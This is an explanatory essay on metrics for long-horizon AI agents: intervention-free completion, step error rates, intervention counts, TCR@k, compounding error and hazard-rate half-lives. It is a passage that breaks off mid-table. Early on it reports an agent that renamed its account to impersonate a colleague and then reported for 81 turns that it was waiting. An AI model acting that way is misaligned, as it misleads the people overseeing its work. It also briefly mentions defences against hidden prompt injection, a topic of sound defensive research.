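# Intervention-free completion as a metric for long-horizon AI agents

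## What does it mean for an AI agent to finish a task without human intervention?

The intervention-free completion rate is the share of an AI agent's attempts at a task that end in a correct result without a person stepping in. Evaluators also commonly score agents on long tasks by counting their wrong steps or how often a person has to correct them. These three measures can disagree about which of two agents is better, even though they all draw on records of the same work.

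### Agents, steps and runs

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes a loop in which the model observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool, updates its memory, checks the outcome and then repeats the process. A step is one action and its result. Whoever keeps the log decides where one step ends and the next begins, so opening a file, changing a line and saving it may be three steps in one log and one in another.

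The harness is the software that drives the loop, and it affects results a good deal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

A run, sometimes called a trial or episode, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. It produces a transcript, the full record of what the agent did, and an outcome, the state of things when the agent stops. Completion depends on the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with a flight booking. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

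Researchers disagree about how to measure a task's length. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of actions it requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that no single count is enough, and their main example is a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the failure. A run can also be long because the agent is failing, since repeated errors can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations.

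Wang and colleagues therefore call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on tracking state, respecting dependencies or recovering from mistakes over repeated interactions. An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't depend on how the log is divided.

### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is any human act during a run that changes what the agent does next. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these acts into three kinds. Clarification supplies missing information before the agent commits itself, feedback corrects or refines its intermediate work, and control means approving, vetoing or taking over an action. Either the person or the agent can start the exchange, so answering the agent's question also counts as an intervention.

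One of the airline tasks shows why it matters whether an agent can ask the user questions. The customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day, but the opening request mentions only the cheapest flight. Working alone, the agent kept the original business cabin and failed. When it could ask the customer, it learned that the cabin should be economy and passed.

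To count interventions, evaluators must also decide which human actions to include and how to group them. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) treats one unbroken stretch of human control as one event, however many actions the person takes. VirtusLab's *Agent Autonomy Score*, a software company's guide for engineering teams, counts answering a clarifying question, editing the agent's code, starting a test run by hand, fixing a failed test so that the agent can continue, and revising the task partway through. But it advises teams to leave out checkpoints they planned in advance, such as a human decision on security design. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) does count approvals, along with clarifications and corrections.

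### Three families of measure

The per-step error rate has the finest grain:

per-step error rate = wrong steps ÷ steps scored

*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that operate software through its screen, reports a version of this rate beside the success rate. It measures the share of scorable steps that deviate from the task, excluding steps in which the agent only waits or declares itself finished. How waiting is counted can change the rate greatly. In the failed run with the renamed account, a grader who marks only the renaming and the misdirected message as wrong gets 2 errors in 98 steps, or about 2%. A grader who also marks the 81 steps of waiting as wrong gets 83 errors, or about 85%. Excluding the waiting leaves 2 errors in 17 steps, or about 12%.

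An intervention rate replaces wrong steps with human acts:

intervention rate = interventions ÷ steps (or hours, or tasks)

AlShikh and colleagues turn this upside down so that a higher number is better, and call the result the Autonomy Index:

Autonomy Index = 1 − (interventions ÷ steps)

In their example, people intervened five times in a 50-step financial audit, for an index of 0.9. If the same audit had been logged as 100 smaller steps, the five interventions would have given an index of 0.95.

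The numerator varies as well. *UniIntervene* (2026), a study of a robot arm learning with human help, divides steps under intervention by total steps, so a long takeover counts more than a brief one. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives a formula that calculates this share for each run and then averages over runs, so short and long runs count equally. Guo and colleagues distinguish frequency, which is intervention events per action, from intensity, which is human steps per agent step.

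*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025), an early test of web agents under supervision, shows how much these versions can differ. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, an average run had 7.5 steps, and the person took 1.14 of them in 0.73 interventions. A paper could report the "intervention rate" as about 10% (interventions per step), 15% (the human share of all steps) or 18% (human steps per agent step).

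The last family looks at whole runs:

intervention-free completion rate = runs that end in a correct result with no intervention ÷ all runs

The metric has no settled name. VirtusLab calls it the Agent Autonomy Score, *Co-Sight Harness* (2026) reports "unattended completion", and others use "zero-intervention rate". "Completion rate" can mislead, because in *How GUI Agents Fail* it means the share of a task's required transitions that the agent completes, so a failed run can still get most of the credit.

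Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, offer the most general form, the task completion rate with at most k interventions, or TCR@k:

TCR@k = tasks completed correctly with k or fewer interventions ÷ all tasks

The completion rate at k is the share of tasks an agent finishes with at most k human interventions. At k = 0 this is intervention-free completion, and with no limit on k it is the ordinary completion rate, which includes tasks finished with help. The paper tests defences that stop an agent from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. It counts an intervention whenever an action breaks a security policy and so needs a person's approval. No person took part in the tests, so the count assumes that one would have approved. Using this measure, the paper identifies an unfair comparison in earlier work, which scored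 protected agents at k = 0 and unprotected agents with unlimited k, then attributed the difference in scores to the defences.

The three families are related, but none can replace another without extra assumptions. For instance, converting a per-step error rate into a completion rate requires a theory of how errors build up over a run. An intervention rate also depends on the person watching, who may miss an error or intervene needlessly.

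### When nobody may help, and when somebody may

Most benchmarks avoid the issue by allowing no help. Wu and colleagues observe that in general agent benchmarks, the user typically hands over the task and then takes no further part. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent receives a reported problem from a public software project, and its solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can finish, and Anthropic describes the setting of METR's tests as one with no human interaction. On benchmarks like these, the success rate is the intervention-free completion rate, and the intervention rate is uninformative because it is always zero.

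τ-bench is a partial exception, since a second AI model plays a customer and talks with the agent throughout. The benchmark makes this conversation part of the task, although a strict count would include the customer's answers as interventions.

When people supervise an agent, you can't tell from a single success rate what the agent did by itself. Ou and colleagues gave their agent 27 web tasks, and it completed 48% of them alone. When a person could pause it and take over, the pair completed 95%, compared with 89% for people working without the agent. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of jobs from a real labour market, separates first attempts from attempts after human feedback. Between 18% and 23% of the jobs that had failed succeeded after one round of feedback. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adding a human partner recovered up to 65.4% of the tasks that the agent had failed alone. In each case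 the aided figure measures the agent and its helper together, so it is little guide to how the agent would do by itself.

Readers also can't calculate the missing share of runs without intervention from the average number of interventions. The average of 0.73 per run in *CowPilot* could mean that people intervened once in 73% of runs and never in the other 27%, or that they intervened about seven times in 10% of runs and never in the other 90%.

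*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) reports both a completion rate and a zero-intervention rate for the same runs. Its agent writes and runs scripts for an engineering simulation program, on simple problems such as a beam under load. Three versions of the agent each attempted the same 50 tasks three times, for 150 runs per version. In the best version, the model read the error log after a failure and rewrote the script. This version completed 92.7% of its runs (139) and had a zero-intervention rate of 84% (126), so at least 13 of the completed runs were not fully autonomous.

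Even the 84% is an upper limit on intervention-free completion in the strict sense. The formula counts runs with the top autonomy score whether or not they were completed. "Completed" is also a loose word here, since it means that the program produced at least one image. (A human rater who inspected the images gave them 3.59 points out of 4 on average, so most were good.)

A second version of the agent, which repaired its scripts by fixed rules, completed 77.3% of runs and had a zero-intervention rate of 0%. Lin and colleagues attribute the zero to a confirmation step in which somebody had to approve each patched script before it ran again. If they had followed VirtusLab's advice and left planned checkpoints out of the count, the rate would presumably have been well above zero for the same agent. A third version, which made one attempt with no repair, completed 69.3% of runs and also had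 a zero-intervention rate of 0%, which the confirmation step does not explain. I would put weight on the gap between 92.7% and 84%, and very little on the two zeros.

### Two agents and one migration

Ranking two agents by task completion can give the opposite order from ranking them by autonomy. AlShikh and colleagues compared an agent that relies on external tools with one that relies on written-out reasoning. The tool-based agent completed more tasks (85.1% against 81.7%) but had the lower Autonomy Index (0.85 against 0.91). These figures come from a simulation with made-up performance levels, so they show only that such a reversal is possible.

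In a hypothetical example, a company uses two AI agents, A and B, to move its invoices from an old accounting system to a new one. Each batch of invoices is one run of 100 steps, and each agent does 100 runs. A person watches and corrects the agents where necessary, and every run ends in a correct result. Agent A finishes 80 runs without help and needs five corrections in each of the other 20, while agent B finishes 40 without help and needs one correction in each of the other 60.

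| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed in the end | 100% | 100% |
| Interventions in total | 100 | 60 |
| Interventions per 100 steps | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Autonomy Index | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Runs completed with no intervention (k = 0) | 80% | 40% |
| Runs completed with at most one (k = 1) | 80% | 100% |
| Runs completed with at most five (k = 5) | 100% | 100% |

If each correction fixes exactly one wrong step, and the agents make no other errors, the per-step error rates are 1% for A and 0.6% for B, so B leads on that measure too. A's errors cluster in a few bad runs, while B's are spread thinly over many. A leads only when no corrections are allowed (k = 0). B leads when one correction is allowed per run, and the two are level at five.

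A needs no corrections in four runs out of five, but many in the remaining one. B needs fewer corrections in total, but it needs one in most runs. An evaluator has to decide whether to rank A higher because it finishes twice as many runs unaided, or B higher because it needs fewer corrections.

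## Why can an agent that rarely errs still fail most long tasks?

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can still fail most 100-step tasks, because a single wrong step may be enough to spoil the result. Suppose a task has N necessary steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and an error at one step makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and so on up to N:

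chance of completing the task = p^N

If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang and colleagues point out. With a probability of 0.999, it takes about 693 steps.

| Steps right | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
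| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with a tenth of the errors can do tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

Engineers knew this rule long before AI agents existed. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their systems, traces it to the German team that developed the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. Eric Pieruschka's theory was that if one part survives with probability *p*, a set of *n* identical parts survives with probability *p*ⁿ. Engineers sometimes call this Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. It applies to a series system. According to NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, the parts of such a system must fail independently, and the first failure must bring down the whole system. A system with backup parts needs a different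 formula.

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same rule to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide, which gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. For an agent, n counts actions instead of tokens, so it is much smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.

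### Small gains near perfection

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the formula. They solved it for the length of task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^N equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(p) = ln(s), so

horizon length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that is 0.693 ÷ 0.01005, or the 69 steps above. When p is close to 1, the horizon length at 50% is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

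An extra percentage point of accuracy therefore lengthens the 50% horizon far more for a good agent than for a mediocre one. Going from 90% to 91% lengthens it from 6.6 steps to 7.3, while going from 98% to 99% lengthens it from 34 to 69, and reaching 99.5% lengthens it to 138. The number of steps added by a small improvement is inversely proportional to the square of the error rate, so it is about 100 times as large at 99% accuracy as at 90%.

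Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that slow gains on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. If each model in a series doubled the 50% horizon of the one before, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, their step accuracies would have to be about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone looking only at step accuracy would see gains of 21 points, then 13, then 8, shrinking to about 1, and might conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the length of task a model can complete may be a better indicator of economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

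Part of this illusion comes from reporting the share of correct steps instead of the error rate. In the same series, the error rate falls from 50% to 29%, 16%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, roughly halving each time. An evaluator who plotted error rates on a logarithmic scale would see steady progress without running any long tasks. So the argument gives evaluators good reason to distrust percentages close to 100, but not yet to stop measuring steps.

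### From steps to a half-life

Step size is a convention of the log, but under this formula it doesn't change the predicted completion rate. If an agent gets 99% of small steps right, and every ten small steps are grouped into one large step, it gets 0.99^10, or about 90%, of the large steps right. A task of 100 small steps becomes one of 10 large steps, and the chance of completing it is about 37% either way.

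Since the size of the steps doesn't matter, we can shrink them until length becomes continuous. Instead of an error rate per step, the agent then has a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far. Call it λ, and suppose it stays constant. If we cut a task of length t into n thin slices, the agent gets through each slice with probability of about 1 − λt/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices get thinner, this approaches

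S(t) = e^(−λt)

The survival curve S(t) is the share of runs that have not failed by length t. With a constant hazard rate λ, it halves over every 0.693 ÷ λ of length, which is the half-life. If the hazard rate is 1% per minute, the half-life is 69 minutes, so half of the runs survive for 69 minutes, a quarter for 139 and an eighth for 208.

The exponential distribution is the only one with a constant failure rate, as NIST's *Exponential* notes. With a constant rate, how long an agent has already run without failing doesn't affect its chance of failing in the next minute. An agent that has got through the first 69 minutes has a 50% chance of getting through the next 69, the same chance it had at the start. Products often fail at a constant rate for most of their lives, after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out.

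### Ord's constant-hazard argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI agents have a roughly constant hazard rate over the length of a task. He used METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, not by how long the agent runs. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is its half-life.

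METR fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates. Ord fitted exponential curves to the same data for six agents and found that they matched it better than METR's for some agents and worse for others, but about as well overall. The exponential has one adjustable number and METR's curve has two, so Ord argued that the simpler curve should be the default unless there was a reason in the data to abandon it.

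Ord also suggested that success declines in about this way because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task. The subtasks needn't be equal in length. The chance of success would be the same for one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks.

This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work may not manage two days' work, even when the second day is no harder than the first. An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81%.

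We can use the same reasoning to calculate how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be more reliable. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p) ÷ ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q, whatever the agent's half-life. The last column below lists the horizons for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, calculated using Ord's ratios.

| Required success rate | Horizon relative to the 50% horizon | Example |
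|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 73 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 42 seconds |

Ord could check only the 80% figure against a measurement. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of about 1/4 instead of the predicted 1/3. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. The ratios for 99% and 99.9%, which matter most to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with important work, are extrapolations.

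They also imply long delays. Ord assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months, as METR had then reported. If so, agents would reach 80% success at a given task length about one year after reaching 50%, 99% after about four years, and 99.9% after about six.

The edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) published by the research group Forethought adds an argument that doesn't require a constant hazard rate. Dividing the hazard rate by some factor throughout a task multiplies the horizon at every success rate by that factor, whatever the shape of the survival curve. No other change lengthens all the horizons by the same factor. METR had found almost the same doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons (212 and 213 days), which suggests that newer models' chance of failing fell by about the same proportion at every stage of a task.

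Ord claimed only that the hazard rate looked roughly constant on this set of tasks. He left open whether a formal statistical test would favour the exponential curve, whether other sets of tasks would show the same pattern, and why people's success seemed to decline more slowly than an exponential.

In February 2026 Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task. A value of 1 means the rate is constant, but the estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which means it falls. This changes the ends of the curve much more than the middle. At exactly 0.6, the 99% horizon would be less than 1/1,000 of the 50% horizon, instead of the 1/70 implied by a constant rate. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull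 and gives a different estimate, so Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The last rows of the table are best read as what a constant hazard rate would imply, not as forecasts.

The falling hazard rate may be an effect of averaging over easy and hard tasks, as Ord suggested in a footnote to the first essay. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 10%. Average success is then 63% on 10-step tasks and 47% on 20-step tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, success at 20 steps would be only 39%, the square of 63%. The agent therefore appears to become more reliable as it goes on, even though its hazard rate is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot, by itself, rule out this explanation.

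### What the formula leaves out

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says that the algebra in LeCun's version of the argument is sound and that the dispute is over its assumptions about errors. The simple formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, every error ruins the result, and the agent never corrects a mistake.

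Average accuracy can hide a step that the agent always gets wrong. If an agent gets 99 steps right every time and always fails the hundredth, its average accuracy is 99%, and the formula gives a completion rate of 0.99^100, or about 37%, but the true rate is zero. If errors are independent, uneven difficulty within a task always makes the true completion rate lower than the rate calculated from average accuracy.

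Dependence between errors can make the completion rate higher or lower than the formula predicts. When errors cluster in a few bad runs, more of the other runs are error-free, so the rate is higher. But if one mistake leads to others, an evaluator who measured accuracy on short tasks will overestimate the completion rate on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports such a case, in which the model Qwen3 30B completed 22% of long tasks when its results on short ones implied 33%.

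Many errors are harmless. An agent may open the wrong file, find nothing useful and then open the right one. A strict grader would mark one step as wrong, but the mistake doesn't affect the result.

Recovery probably matters most. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run can become contaminated, and a contaminated run can recover or fail for good. Using two of their illustrative values, suppose a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never recovers, only 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, which matches the simple formula. If it has a 10% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, 36% are clean at the end, and with a 50% chance, 73% are. All three agents have the same 3% chance of making an error at each clean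 step, so a test that measured only that would rate them the same.

Agents have more opportunities to recover when they get feedback that they have made a mistake. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When Lean rejects an invalid step, the model can go back and try another. Miranda argues that if this kind of recovery explains success on long tasks better than (1 − e)^n does, researchers should compare models with and without a checker before abandoning models that write one token at a time.

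### When step accuracy would be enough

The formula gives anyone who needs a whole job done a strong reason to look at completed tasks. On tasks of 100 steps, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 37%, while one that gets 99.9% right completes 90%. If an evaluator reports only step accuracy, the two agents seem nearly equal, and readers have to work out the difference in completion rates, which is what they care about.

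If an agent with step accuracy p completed n-step tasks at a rate of exactly pⁿ, evaluators could measure p on short tasks and calculate the completion rate at any length, including for tasks too long or expensive to run. They could also calculate step accuracy from the completion rate, since completing 37% of 100-step tasks would imply a step accuracy of 99%. The agent with the higher step accuracy would complete more tasks at every length, so the two measures would always rank agents the same way and reporting the completion rate separately would add no information.

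Its value therefore depends on how far real agents depart from the formula. Whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks is an open problem, according to Chen and colleagues.

The two agents in the invoice migration show how far the formula can be from the true completion rate. For A, which has an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a completion rate of 37%, but the true rate is 80% because A's errors cluster. For B, which has an error rate of 0.6%, it gives 55%, but the true rate is 40% because B's errors are spread more evenly than they would be by chance.

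## Do agents' errors compound as the simple formula predicts?

Agents' errors add up over a long run, but the simple formula, p^N, is a poor guide to how fast. In some tests, agents have completed fewer long tasks than it predicts, and in others nearly twice as many. A lot seems to depend on whether the agent finds out about its mistakes.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled test. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it only had to carry out the steps. Later turns required the same work as early ones.

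All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have had no mistakes by then.

The models did worse because their accuracy on single turns fell as the run went on, not simply because they carried old errors forward. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong.

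Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the fall in accuracy, the growing length of the transcript and the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

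Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained only correct answers, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show self-conditioning. With "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Agents built on such models may therefore be less prone to the effect, although this result comes from one family of models on one artificial task.

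Telling a model to check its own work was less effective. When the researchers asked models to verify the running total on every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of space for their growing transcripts. The Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the check. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped more, but this works only when the agent doesn't need the older ones.

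Most agents' work is very different from adding up numbers, so Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). These estimates are rough because the correctness of a step in such tasks is often debatable.

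Wang and colleagues review other evidence that one error makes another more likely. In SWE-agent, an early coding agent, GPT-4 eventually got 90.5% of its file edits to work, but only 57.2% after an edit had failed. The edits that failed may have been harder, though. Wilson Lee's study of the Toolathlon benchmark controls for task difficulty by comparing repeated runs of the same task by the same model. After a tool call that departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

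### Predicting long tasks from short ones

*Beyond pass@1* applies the formula to more ordinary work, using 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The researchers sorted the tasks by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (over 2 hours). Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1% on very long ones.

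The paper predicts success on long tasks by treating each one as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long tasks is 0.758^4, or 33.0%. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

The same calculation for all ten models tells a different story:

| Model | Short tasks completed | Formula's prediction for long tasks | Long tasks completed |
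|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

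Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and only Qwen3 30B did much worse. Even that shortfall is doubtful, because the margin of error on its short-task score is ±8.6 percentage points, which puts the prediction anywhere between 20% and 51%.

The exponent of four is also open to question. A long task takes a person at least 30 minutes and a short one at most 5, so the ratio is at least six. Raising 0.758 to the sixth power gives 19%, below the 22.2% that Qwen3 30B achieved. With an exponent of six, all ten models do better than the formula predicts.

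I don't think this proves that agents recover from their errors. Suppose an agent always succeeds at three-quarters of the kinds of task in a benchmark and always fails at the rest. It would complete 75% of tasks at every length without ever correcting a mistake, while the formula would predict 32% for tasks four times as long.

The time a task takes a person is also an unreliable guide to how many steps an agent needs. According to the paper, a document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Scores with partial credit fell from 0.90 on short programming tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The longer programming tasks may have been harder as well as longer, so this benchmark can't isolate the effect of adding steps.

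### Twenty subtasks in a row

A better comparison is between a long task and its own parts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. The researchers generated 13 simulated business systems, called worlds, each with a sequence of up to 20 subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly data transfer has failed because a login token has expired, and the agent must renew the token and report the current reading.

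Each subtask also exists as a separate task, so the researchers could multiply the subtasks' individual success rates and compare the product with the success rate on the whole chain.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks on average. If failures were independent, it would pass 0.949^20, or about 35%, of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, because there were only eleven full-length worlds, but even its lower bound is above the prediction.

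In two of the eleven worlds, none of the 19 models ever passed the full chain. The grader there checked intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention, although a correct solution existed. In the other nine worlds, the formula predicted an average pass rate of 41.4% across all models, but the actual average was 74.4%. On chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%, so the gap grew as the chains got longer.

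Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is lenient grading of intermediate work. A chain passes if the final answer, the final state, and any earlier results that later subtasks depend on are right. The agent can skip or fail other subtasks without penalty, and half of the successful runs on 20-subtask chains in those nine worlds used 14 or fewer tool calls. The second is real competence. A model that can handle the early subtasks in a world can usually handle the later ones too, so its failures cluster rather than occurring at random.

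The grading alone could account for most of the gap. If only six of the 20 subtasks had to go right, the formula would give GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 0.949^6, or 73%, almost exactly what it achieved. Wan and colleagues did not measure how much each explanation contributes. Their result shows that not all 20 subtasks in a chain are necessary, but it doesn't show how errors on the necessary ones build up.

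Under the simple formula, a longer chain is riskier because every step adds some risk. But most failures on full-length chains came from one step, the final answer, in two of the nine worlds. Of the 219 full-length runs that failed, 169 (77%) had brought the simulated system to the correct final state and failed only on the final answer, for example by giving a wrong value or leaving out a field. All but two of these 169 runs came from those two worlds.

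### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

METR's data cover tasks of many lengths but don't include shorter and longer versions of the same task. Researchers have nevertheless used the data to study whether an agent's hazard rate changes during a task.

Hamilton's (2026) analysis persuaded Ord to give up the idea of a constant hazard rate. Hamilton compared METR's S-shaped curve with the Weibull using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. METR's curve scored better for seven models and the Weibull for seven others.

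Hamilton's estimates of the Weibull's extra parameter were all below 1, the value for a constant rate. They were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. The data are evidence against a constant rate across METR's tasks as a whole, but they don't show whether the Weibull or METR's curve is right. The two curves are almost identical for tasks of medium difficulty but far apart for very easy ones. Ord points out that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull as on METR's curve.

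Hamilton found the falling rate reassuring because it suggests that agents overcome problems as they go along, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. The average risk among surviving runs falls from 5.5% at the start to 1.1% after 50 steps, because by then almost all the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

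Zhao proves that with some mixtures of easy and hard tasks, the hazard rate could even rise during every task and still seem to fall in the overall curve.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard rate is constant within a task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the task length at which an agent succeeds twice in a row half the time should be half its ordinary 50% horizon. This length should be less than half the horizon if the hazard rate falls during a task, and more than half if it rises.

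Zhao's median estimates for the best models in METR's two datasets are about 70% and 76% of the ordinary horizon, which points to a rising hazard rate. The calculation assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It is also sensitive to the choice of tasks. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer dataset that people had been timed on, the result was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten best models.

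Even a real rise could occur either because errors compound within a task or because longer tasks are harder for agents than the extra human time suggests. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can distinguish these causes.

### How recovery changes the arithmetic

In the three-state model of Wang and colleagues, where a run is clean, contaminated or failed, three probabilities control what happens at each step:

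- q is the chance that a clean run becomes contaminated.
- r is the chance that a contaminated run recovers and becomes clean again.
- b is the chance that a contaminated run fails for good.

The shares of runs in each state after the next step are then

clean = (1 − q) × clean now + r × contaminated now

contaminated = q × clean now + (1 − r − b) × contaminated now

failed = failed now + b × contaminated now

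Take q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25. After one step, 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated. After two steps, 94.8% are clean, 5.0% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. Repeating the calculation up to 100 steps, with different chances of recovery, gives these results:

| Chance of recovery per contaminated step (r) | Errors the agent eventually repairs | Runs not yet failed after 100 steps | Runs clean after 100 steps |
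|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
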